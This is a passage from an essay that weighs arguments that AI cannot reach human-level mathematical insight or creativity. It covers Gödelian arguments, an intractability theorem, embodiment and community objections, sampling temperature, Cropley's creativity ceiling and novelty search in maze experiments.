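5. But F′ has exactly the resources I have just used, namely my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F. So F′ can prove the sentence after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument, but he eventually traced the problem to the claim in step 2 that I know my reasoning to be sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine. The contradiction arises for any thinker who is completely certain of being consistent and can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that is true exactly when the thinker does not believe G. The thinker can work out that believing G would make it inconsistent.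 Because it is certain of its own consistency, it concludes that it does not believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so the thinker now believes G and has contradicted itself.

Penrose replied that the trouble comes from letting the thinker have beliefs about everything. He restricts his argument to what he calls P-sentences, claims that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence G is not a P-sentence. Penrose describes an imaginary oracle that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones, and that also trusts itself. This oracle involves no contradiction, so trusting oneself is not always incoherent.

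This answers Chalmers's proof as it stands but leaves the premise open to doubt. The oracle, as Penrose says, is not a computer. If a mathematician is a sound formal system, that system cannot prove the statement of its own consistency, which is a P-sentence. So an opponent can still deny that mathematicians have the unassailable knowledge of their own soundness that step 2 requires. It is also unclear how "I am F", which is not a P-sentence, can serve as an axiom in step 2. Penrose acknowledges this worry and refers to a longer treatment in his book.

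Mathematicians' errors give some reason to doubt the premise. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until Percy Heawood did eleven years later. Penrose regards such errors as correctable and irrelevant to what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He warns that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. That seems too strong, because people can rely on arithmetic without being infallible about it. Feferman adds that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be carried out in systems no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic.

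The logician Feferman agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but writes that the Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his view. He found several technical errors in Penrose's book, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men agree that the errors don't affect the main argument. Feferman doubts the computational model because mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by mechanically listing every possible proof until the right one turns up, and "there is no formula for mathematical success." This is a good objection to programs that search exhaustively, but computers can also use rules of thumb, and a trained neural network doesn't list every proof either.

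Most logicians think the argument fails, though they don't all agree on where the fallacy lies. *Orchestrated objective reduction*, an encyclopedia article on Penrose's theory of consciousness, quotes the philosopher John Burgess on both points. Penrose went on to look for the uncomputable process his conclusion requires. He proposed that it involves quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. One of his reviewers, Stanley Klein, objected that the brain is probably too warm and floppy for such effects to influence its activity.

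### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations can't be settled by any proof the human mind could conceive.

Suppose a machine could prove everything people can prove about whole numbers, and everything it proves is true. The machine has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which it cannot prove. People can't prove the sentence either, since they can prove only what the machine can. So someone who believes the mind is a machine has to accept that there are mathematical truths people can't prove. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the idea that such truths exist. Even if he did, that was a belief about the power of human reason and not part of the theorem. Nothing we know about mathematicians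 seems to rule out truths that they will never be able to prove.

The philosopher George Boolos urged caution even about the either/or statement. In a passage that Feferman quotes, he says it isn't obvious what it means to call the human mind a finite machine, and that representing a mind as a program leaves entirely open how the program represents it.

### A theorem about learning from examples

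A more recent argument starts from the opposite assumption, that human thought *is* a form of computation. Even then, it might be impossible in practice to find the right program by training on data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. According to their abstract, creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and the AI systems that people build in the short run are "at best decoys."

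A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. For example, trying every setting of 300 on-off switches would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem she faces. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

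Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*_s] ≥ |*B*_s| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*_s is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in that situation, and *n* is the size of the input. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that guesses at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do better than that by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, though not too quickly. Her method of finding the program also doesn't have to work every time.

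The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Computer scientists have shown that this is intractable under standard assumptions. But if Dr Ingenia had a method that could learn from any source of examples, she could apply it to the labelled strings and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such method can exist.

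Guerzhoy's objection concerns the words "any source". In the informal part of the paper, D is a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. If D is human behaviour, nobody has shown that a method for learning it would also work on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. If D can be any such source, the theorem means only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades.

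He shows that the same proof would apply if the task were to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, or even to sort images by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Since the brightness task is easy to learn, the conclusion must claim more than the proof establishes.

Human behaviour is structured rather than arbitrary. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regular structure of natural scenes. Learning systems have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others, and a system whose biases suit the data can learn what a blind search could not. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That claim is more defensible, but developers make such assumptions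 whenever they choose a network's design.

Guerzhoy also considers an attempt to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to predict from examples. People usually need pen and paper for such work, and if the training data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may be hard but uninteresting. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages in a cipher whose random key is kept secret, and it would be odd to count this as a limit on AI. Guerzhoy says only that nobody has proved human-like AI possible or impossible, and that a successful proof would have to define "human-like" precisely.

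The theorem's low standard for success is another reason to doubt that it describes real training. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. If human writing were as hard to learn as the worst case in the proof, it would be very surprising for training to work at all. Still, no single success can contradict a theorem about how the resources needed grow with the size of a problem.

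### What machine proofs of hard theorems show

Even if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that would not strictly refute either argument. Lucas says that each machine has at least one truth it cannot produce, but it may still produce others. He expected machines to outdo human minds one day, perhaps "in nearly all respects", and called the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might acquire a mind of its own, although he would then no longer call it a machine. His argument does not imply that AI will level off, since customers would not notice if a system could do every job in mathematics except recognise its own Gödel sentence.

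Penrose held that mathematical understanding is beyond computation, and doubted that either natural selection or deliberate AI construction could produce an algorithm to match it. Many readers could reasonably have concluded that difficult proofs need such understanding, and that machines would therefore stall well below the level of human specialists. Machine proofs count against that expectation, since a machine that proves what specialists could not has either acquired the understanding or found the proof without it. Penrose could still say that no machine will ever capture *everything* mathematicians can perceive in principle, but this gives no reason to expect machines to fail to prove any particular theorem.

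The intractability theorem is even less relevant, because it concerns programs that imitate human behaviour across all situations. A program can be excellent at mathematics even if it imitates people poorly. It can also learn from the results of an automatic proof checker instead of from examples of human behaviour, and the theorem does not cover that kind of training.

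## Does creativity depend on a body, a life or a community?

Penrose looked inside brain cells for something that no computer could imitate. Other critics of AI argue that creative people draw on their bodies, lives and communities, and that a computer program has none of these. They don't think their argument needs a special physical process.

Some of these critics conclude that machines will never produce certain things, such as a great novel or a new style of music. Others are concerned with what a machine's work would mean or who would deserve credit for it, much as buyers care whether a painting is a Vermeer or a perfect copy. A view about meaning or credit, like a definition of creativity that requires intentions, gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

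### Know-how and the body

In the 1960s most AI researchers tried to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled people don't work from rules. Someone learning to drive or dance follows rules at first, slowly and awkwardly, but at some point hands control over to the body. Dreyfus thought the learner has then acquired something more flexible than the same rules made unconscious, because it copes with situations that no rule mentions. For example, scratching our back takes a quite different movement from scratching an ear, not just a longer reach, and we make both movements without doing any geometry.

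Dreyfus thought that perception was a bodily skill too. In his view, a sense of the whole guides people to the details. For example, a beat is syncopated only as part of a rhythm, and someone who expects water but sips milk may for a moment taste neither. A digital computer, he argued, has to build the whole from details that somebody has defined separately. He concluded that complex pattern recognition, which he considered basic to all intelligent behaviour, requires a body.

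Speech recognition was one of Dreyfus's main examples. Machines at the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, and he thought further progress was unlikely because people hear the same sound waves differently depending on the meaning they expect. Phones now take dictation from almost anyone. Dreyfus was right that expected meaning matters, and probably right that hand-written rules would never have captured it. But systems without bodies succeeded by learning from recordings.

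Dreyfus saw early on that learning systems might escape his objection. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart suggested that common sense about liquids and solids is a skill that children pick up by playing with them for years, not a theory. A neural network also learns from examples. The brothers discussed a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Some of its internal units corresponded roughly to ideas such as generation or nationality, but most corresponded to nothing that people have a word for. The brothers thought such networks might show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a theory of the world.

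Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, finds strong similarities between neural networks and what Michael Polanyi, one of Dreyfus's sources, called tacit knowing, which is knowledge people use without being able to spell it out. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims that no complete set of human-readable rules could describe what makes language models valuable. Cheng reasons that such a set would amount to an expert system, an older kind of program built from hand-written rules, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But this comparison shows only that the rule sets people have managed to write are weaker. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire a kind of tacit knowledge that does involve rules, which the network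 represents implicitly. Dreyfus's objection does not apply on either Cheng's or Budding's account, because nobody has to write the rules down.

The brothers also doubted that a network would pick the generalisation people find appropriate, since many generalisations fit the same examples. They suggested that it might need human desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can get hurt. This was a reasonable guess in 1988, but training on human writing seems to offer an easier way, since the text is full of evidence about what people find sensible. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that the objection to rules doesn't apply to networks, but argues that they reduce context to a calculation of how close words are to one another, without *caring* about what is relevant. That may be true, but the lack of care would limit what a network can do only if the calculation kept picking out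 the wrong things.

Martin and Williams note in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that Dreyfus died in 2017, before chatbots were widely available. His argument is about what machines can do, so if correct, it would bear on the growth of AI. The evidence on language and perception has gone against it. It is more persuasive about manual skills such as pottery, where people write down little of what they know. Even there, he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial body if its components were enough like human ones.

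### Changing a community's standards

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly grants machines much more than Dreyfus did. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), he says we could easily build a machine whose music differed from today's as much as Schoenberg's differed from that of his time. The machine would only need to modify its own rules of composition. Kelly denies that this would make it creative in the way Schoenberg was.

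Kelly's reason is that creativity depends on a community. When Schoenberg conducted a concert in Vienna in 1913, a riot broke out, but people eventually heard in his music a vision of what the modern world should be, and this changed their understanding of what music is. Schoenberg didn't have to intend that vision, but listeners had to be able to interpret his music that way. Kelly thinks people can't do this once they know that an algorithm produced the music, just as they wouldn't call a monkey a great playwright for typing *Othello* by accident. The comparison doesn't fit a program that regularly produces good work, because regular success isn't an accident.

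Kelly admits that AlphaGo was creative "in some important sense". Experts learned from it that opening moves they had long thought bad could lead to victory. But he calls Go a toy domain, because a strategy is good if and only if it wins, whereas in art, philosophy and politics people can change their minds about what counts as good. The difference is real, but Go players revised their standards for a good opening because of a machine, so communities can adopt ideas from a machine, at least where they can see that the ideas work.

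Kelly argues that a machine could never massively surpass people in mathematical creativity. The argument is that if experts can follow an AI's claimed proof of an important open problem, the AI has not massively surpassed them, and if they can't, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it *to* someone. But following a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a machine that settled a hundred famous conjectures in a week, with proofs that specialists could read, would have surpassed the specialists by any ordinary standard. And if people could not yet follow a proof that a computer had checked, they might refuse to call it a proof, but they would still have good reason to believe the result.

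Kelly would say that even the hundred proofs fell short of Emmy Noether or Alexander Grothendieck, who persuaded other mathematicians to adopt new forms of reasoning. Similarly, he says that Fitzgerald, Lorentz and Poincaré had already written down the equations of special relativity, but Einstein gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could explain it to others. That seems right about credit, and an AI that could find equations but never explain them would also be less useful to physicists. But Kelly doesn't show that a machine couldn't produce the explanation. He says that if one did, and physicists took it as an attempt to persuade them, they would have to treat the machine as they would a person.

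*The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* distinguishes three concepts of creativity. The institutional concept depends on what a museum or prize committee values, the scientific concept concerns how a system generates ideas, and the existential concept concerns what creating does for a person's life. Institutions can revise their values. Critics once disputed whether photography was an art, and it now has its own museums. New York's Museum of Modern Art has exhibited Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, and a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won first place in the digital category of a state fine arts competition. A person presented the work in both cases, so neither shows a community accepting a machine as the artist. According to the essay, museums are also likely to resist, because they pride themselves on selectiveness and mastery.

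Kelly says that people may come to see machines as creative, and that we would then have "denigrated ourselves." He compares AI to a trumpet, which helps a musician to be creative without being creative itself. His argument is mainly about meaning and credit. It concerns how people ought to regard AI, not what AI will be unable to do, so someone could agree with him completely and still expect AI to keep improving.

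### Thousands of choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang focuses on how a work is made, rather than on how people receive it, as Kelly does. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art results from making many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, because the writer chooses almost every word. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang says the program can average other writers' choices, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

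A program can fill in the rest in other ways. A language model chooses each word based on everything before it rather than averaging whole stories, so a strange opening makes strange continuations more likely. Developers can also reward it for stories that readers like, or have it write fifty drafts and keep the best. AlphaGo's unconventional moves came partly from a search through possible continuations. A similar search in fiction needs a way to tell good drafts from bad ones, and there is no objective score for that. Chiang's worry about blandness is therefore reasonable, but readers have to settle it by reading what the programs write.

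People can also add choices by working with a program repeatedly. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the image generator DALL-E 2, revising his prompts as he went, to get twenty for an exhibition. Chiang finds the pictures striking and accepts that someone who controlled a program this closely could deserve to be called an artist. He doubts that companies will build tools for such people, because companies want to sell images that take little effort to make. He may be right about the market, but that would not limit the technology itself.

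Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has none because it doesn't feel or desire anything. It can print "I'm happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. He adds that a person's apology can be valuable even though millions of people have used the same words. He discusses a Google advertisement in which a father uses the chatbot Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew it after a backlash. Chiang says that the girl's own letter would probably have looked like countless others, and that its value would have come from her sincerity.

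The example works because the two letters could be equally well written. It supports Chiang's view that people care who is speaking, but gives no reason to think a machine's letter would be worse prose. His argument about choices, by contrast, implies that the work itself will be dull, so a machine that wrote consistently surprising fiction would refute it.

Chiang's essay also compares how quickly animals and programs learn. He reports that rats learned to drive small vehicles after twenty-four practice sessions, whereas AlphaZero, a later program from AlphaGo's developers, played forty-four million games of chess in training. He adopts the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently someone gains new skills. By that definition AlphaZero isn't very intelligent, though it plays chess better than any human. Slow learning matters most where practice is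 scarce or expensive, as in surgery. Chiang says programs might one day do everything people can, but not within a few years of 2024.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, claim that living things can do something no algorithm can. They are interested in affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. People normally use a screwdriver to tighten screws, but they can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block could serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

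1. What someone can use an object for depends on their goals and circumstances, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper does not tell anyone that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from categories that its designers have supplied, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So it can't find a use that those categories don't already contain.
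5. Organisms do find such uses, so no algorithm can do everything that organisms do.

They compare a program to a world of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only those that the design of the bricks allows. A person can also use sticky tape and a cutter to get past those limits.

The first two steps are plausible, but a learner can still add to an open-ended list. Children learn to produce new English sentences even though nobody can list them all. Roli and colleagues concede that someone can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it left out, but they object that the process never ends, so no model will ever contain every possibility. No engineer has ever thought of every use for an engine block either, and a program that keeps adding to its own model could be in the same position.

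They anticipate the reply that neural networks learn categories nobody gave them, and answer that these categories are still implicit in the training data and in the score the designers chose. But this use of "implicit" is too broad. A robot's designers may decide that its camera will deliver a grid of coloured dots, but this hardly determines what the robot can learn to recognise in the dots. Similarly, the cells of the human retina don't restrict people to ideas about light. If everything a robot could learn from the dots is implicit in them, then human ideas are implicit in nerve signals, and the contrast between robots and organisms disappears.

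Their example of a robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block is harder to answer. The robot might discover by moving at random that the block has hard, sharp corners, but it wouldn't know that this was useful. If the solution takes several such steps, with no sign of progress until the last, the robot has to rely on luck. This is a real difficulty for a machine that learns by trial and error without prior knowledge. But people have prior knowledge, and so would a robot controlled by a model that had read about hard corners and brittle shells. A fairer test would be an unfamiliar object with a use that resembles nothing in the training text.

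*How Organisms Come to Know the World* argues that an algorithm can't tell what is relevant because nothing matters to it. Organisms maintain and repair themselves, so things can be good or bad for them, and their actions arise from their own internal history. A forum reply, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, points out that a language model has a history of this kind in the numbers it learned during training and in the text it is working on. That answers the point about history but not the point about self-maintenance. Even so, a person can tell a robot to open a coconut, and that goal then determines what is relevant. Whether AI systems can choose worthwhile goals for themselves is a separate question.

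Simulations of evolution also provide some evidence for the argument. In one called Avida, small programs compete and reproduce, and some have become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues say that simulations like this always stop at a certain level of complexity, and they attribute this to the programs' lack of real agency. The plateaus are real, but a simpler explanation might be that the simulated worlds contain so little. An AI agent that works on the open web, with people and other software, has far more to discover.

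Roli and colleagues, unlike Kelly, draw a conclusion about what machines can produce, so their argument would matter for the growth of AI if it worked. They still think algorithms might achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and they take seriously the objection that nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observing it. They reply that their account of living things explains more, but this doesn't identify a task at which the imitation would fail. In 2023 Jaeger, who had earlier called artificial general intelligence impossible, called it "extremely unlikely" under current methods and specified that he meant intelligence "beyond mere mimicry". One of the 2022 paper's examples of improvisation is plugging a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape, and a robot that could do this by mimicry would still stop the leak.

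## Does optimising for a target work against novelty?

Roli and colleagues' argument applies to all algorithms. Other critics object specifically to optimisation, which is how developers train language models. They argue that a system built to raise a score will produce what is common, already popular or easy to score, and that original work is none of these.

### Improbable words

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program then draws a token at random. If token *i* has the score *z*_i, its probability is

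*p*_i = exp(*z*_i / *t*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *t*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The temperature, *t*, controls how random the choice is.

Suppose that only three words could follow "The cat sat on the": "mat" with a score of 3, "sofa" with 2 and "piano" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. So the probability of "mat" is 20.1 / 28.5, or 70.5 per cent. Other temperatures divide the probability differently:

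| Temperature | mat | sofa | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so "piano" turns up more often. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks "mat". Engineers call this greedy decoding.

The critic William Deresiewicz argues in Persuasion's *Why AI Will Never Rival Human Creativity* that this way of writing rules out good art, because AI makes high-probability choices while artists make strange ones that can look like mistakes. His examples include the African masks in Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, the 40-second chord that ends the Beatles' "A Day in the Life", and Elizabeth Hardwick's phrase "aggressive simplicity" for the old New York aristocracy. AIhub's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025) similarly argues that generating text can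 be seen as "plagiarism, one word at a time", because a word has a high probability when many people have used it in similar contexts in the training text.

But a text can use improbable words without expressing an original idea. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared unusual wording with creativity, using 8,618 judgements by expert writers who closely read passages by people and by AI. Expressions with unusual sequences of words were somewhat more likely to strike the experts as creative, but about 91 per cent of the quarter with the most unusual wording did not strike them that way.

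Original ideas can also come in ordinary words. A writer can explain natural selection in sentences where each word is likely to follow the ones before it. Even a passage made entirely of likely words is very unlikely as a whole. If each of 100 words has a probability of 0.7, the passage has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. A model that favours likely words can therefore still write a new passage, though it may not be worth reading.

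Deresiewicz allows that programmers might code for low-probability choices, but asks how the computer would know whether the results were any good. Raising the temperature doesn't solve that problem. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, gave Llama 2 the instruction "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and asked people to judge a sample of the stories. Higher temperatures went with slightly more novel stories and, more strongly, with less coherent ones. Llama 2 is an old model and the study used a single prompt, but the result is unsurprising, because raising the temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often without making it better at choosing good ones.

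A better argument against next-token prediction concerns planning. To make a pun, a person needs both meanings in mind before starting the sentence. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested small artificial tasks that need a hidden plan of this kind, such as finding new connections in an abstract network of facts. Next-token training was short-sighted and led to too much memorisation, while methods that train on several tokens at once produced more diverse and original results. Adding random noise to the model's input worked about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. These were toy tasks, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in large commercial models. The methods that did better are also algorithms trained by optimisation.

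### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims to have calculated how creative a language model can be. His paper, *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*, appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025. According to the University of South Australia (2025), where he works, the paper gives language models a maximum creativity score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cropley says they "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles."

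The calculation starts from the standard definition of creativity, with "effective" in place of "valuable". Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, reports that Cropley multiplies effectiveness by novelty and treats novelty as a linear inverse of effectiveness. If effectiveness is *x*, the simplest formula that fits this description makes novelty 1 − *x*, so that

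creativity = *x*(1 − *x*) = 1/4 − (*x* − 1/2)²

The square can't be negative, so creativity is at most 1/4, which it reaches when *x* is one half. This matches the ceiling of 0.25 and Dolan's remark that creativity peaks when both qualities are moderate. For example, "mat" might have an effectiveness of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, which gives a creativity of 0.09. "Growling cloud", one of the improbable endings in Dolan's account, might have an effectiveness of 0.05 and a novelty of 0.95, which gives a creativity of about 0.05.

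The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that novelty equals 1 − *x*. If the same assumption applied to people, Shakespeare could not score more than 0.25 either. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, so professionals must score higher. They can do that only if their work can be effective and novel at once. The contrast between people and machines is therefore an assumption of the calculation, not a result of it.

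Cropley treats machines differently because a language model selects words by their probability. He takes a probable word to be effective and an improbable one to be novel. But a word's probability is a poor measure of its effectiveness. Common misconceptions are probable but wrong, and the right answer to a cryptic crossword clue may be one that hardly anybody would guess. Hardwick's "aggressive simplicity" is improbable and apt. Cropley could reply that a model writing in a single pass can use only probability to pick out which improbable phrases are apt. That is a fair concern about such a model, but it doesn't show that aptness and improbability always add up to one.

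*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) proposes a measure that keeps these qualities apart. It defines creative quality as the mutual information between a writer's choices *X* and the constraints *Y* that they have to satisfy, such as plot, character and tone:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) measures how unpredictable the choices are to someone who doesn't know the constraints, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who does. The solution to a good detective story would score highly, because it is hard to guess at first but seems inevitable once the reader has understood every clue. The measure probably leaves out much of what readers value, but it shows that a mathematical definition of surprise and fit need not make them opposites.

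There may still be a real trade-off between novelty and quality. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) cites a 2019 proof by Lav Varshney of a mathematical limit on combining quality with one measure of surprise. But such a limit separates machines from people only if people are exempt from it. The figure of 0.25 also depends on assuming that the trade-off is a straight line. If novelty were 1 − *x*² instead, the maximum would be about 0.38.

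Dolan notes that Cropley assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling and leaves reinforcement learning for future research. This is a large omission, because reinforcement learning can make a model favour outputs that were rare in the training text. The model's most probable outputs may then surprise people.

Search is another way around the ceiling. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a brilliant solution on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts give it a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A person or program then has to recognise the brilliant solution among the failures. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, similarly describes creativity as generation plus selection against a purpose, whereas Cropley's formula covers only generation.

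Cropley also cites studies that rank AI-written stories and solutions around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. These studies tested particular models, and better models could score higher, so the results don't support the claim that a ceiling exists.

### A robot in a maze

A more serious problem for optimisation is that reaching a goal may first require moving away from it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. People have to push their fingers further in before they can escape. An optimiser rewarded for moving the fingers outwards would keep them stuck.

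In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four for the direction of the goal. They bred these networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. Each run had a population of 250 networks and lasted up to 250,000 trials.

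They compared three ways of scoring the networks. Fitness search gave a robot more points the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. Random selection gave out points without regard to what the robot did. Novelty search ignored the goal and gave a robot more points the further it finished from where other robots had finished. Its score was the average distance to the nearest *k* of these earlier positions:

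*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*_k)]

Here *x* is the robot's final position, and *μ*₁ to *μ*_k are its nearest neighbours, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had done something new.

Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot could escape them by weaving through a harder passage. In the hard maze, the successful route first led well away from the goal. The researchers also opened up the hard maze by removing two outer walls. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze:

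| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and fitness search about 56,000. In the hard maze, fitness search did no better than random selection. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated the comparison on three maps, with 50 runs for each method. Fitness search solved the medium map every time but never solved either of the harder ones. Novelty search solved one of the harder maps in 14 of 50 runs, which is far below Lehman and Stanley's 39 out of 40 but still better than fitness search on that map.

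Novelty search also did better than fitness search when Lehman and Stanley used it to evolve a two-legged walker. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 for fitness search. Fitness search rewarded walkers for falling as far forward as possible, which isn't a step towards walking. Novelty search rewarded any new way of falling, and once the walkers had used up the simple ways to fall, they had to stay upright to do something new.

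The target in the maze was a bad one because it measured distance to the goal straight through the walls. Measuring distance along the corridors would have led the robots to the goal, but writing that score would have required already knowing the route. Lehman and Stanley think ambitious problems are usually like this, because people can't say in advance which intermediate steps to reward.

Novelty search has weaknesses. When the robots could leave the maze, they could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside, and they learned little about the maze. Someone also has to choose what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, the method solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Even a robot that finishes somewhere new every time soon becomes boring to watch. The researchers accept these limits and warn against concluding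 that novelty search is simply better.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes an attempt to define a more useful kind of novelty. In 2024 a team led by Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind called a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer can't yet predict but could predict better after seeing more of the system's history. A new style of music might meet both conditions. Random noise fails the second because seeing more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next.

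Novelty search is an algorithm that optimises a score, although its target moves as the archive grows. The maze experiment is therefore evidence against optimising for fixed targets, or at least badly chosen ones. It gives no support to the idea that computation cannot produce anything new, and little support to the same idea about optimisation.

### Stanley's wider thesis

Stanley has turned the result into a general thesis about achievement. The 2011 paper ends, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* explains that the more ambitious the objective, the less it helps an optimiser to measure progress towards it.

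In one of Stanley's examples, people bred pictures on a computer, as users of Karl Sims's program did, and produced an image of a skull. Researchers then tried to reproduce it with an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded resemblance to the finished picture. In slides hosted by the Santa Fe Institute, Stanley calls the results after 30,000 generations terrible. The pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons. Budd and Scarfe add the case of YouTube, which began as a video dating site.

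These examples show that some good things have unpredictable origins, but they don't show how often ambitious goals mislead, because nobody has counted the dating sites that didn't turn into something else. People have also reached ambitious goals by pursuing them. Andrew Wiles spent years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and succeeded, though he relied on mathematics that others had developed without that theorem in mind. His case suggests that a fixed goal is most useful when people with other interests have already worked out most of the steps.

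Language models may have benefited from something similar. Developers trained them to predict the next token, and they learned to translate and write code because this helped with prediction. An optimiser with a fixed target can therefore pick up abilities that the target doesn't specify. But people wrote the training text, for all sorts of purposes, so the models had access to a huge collection of intermediate steps that no robot in the maze had.

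### What raters reward

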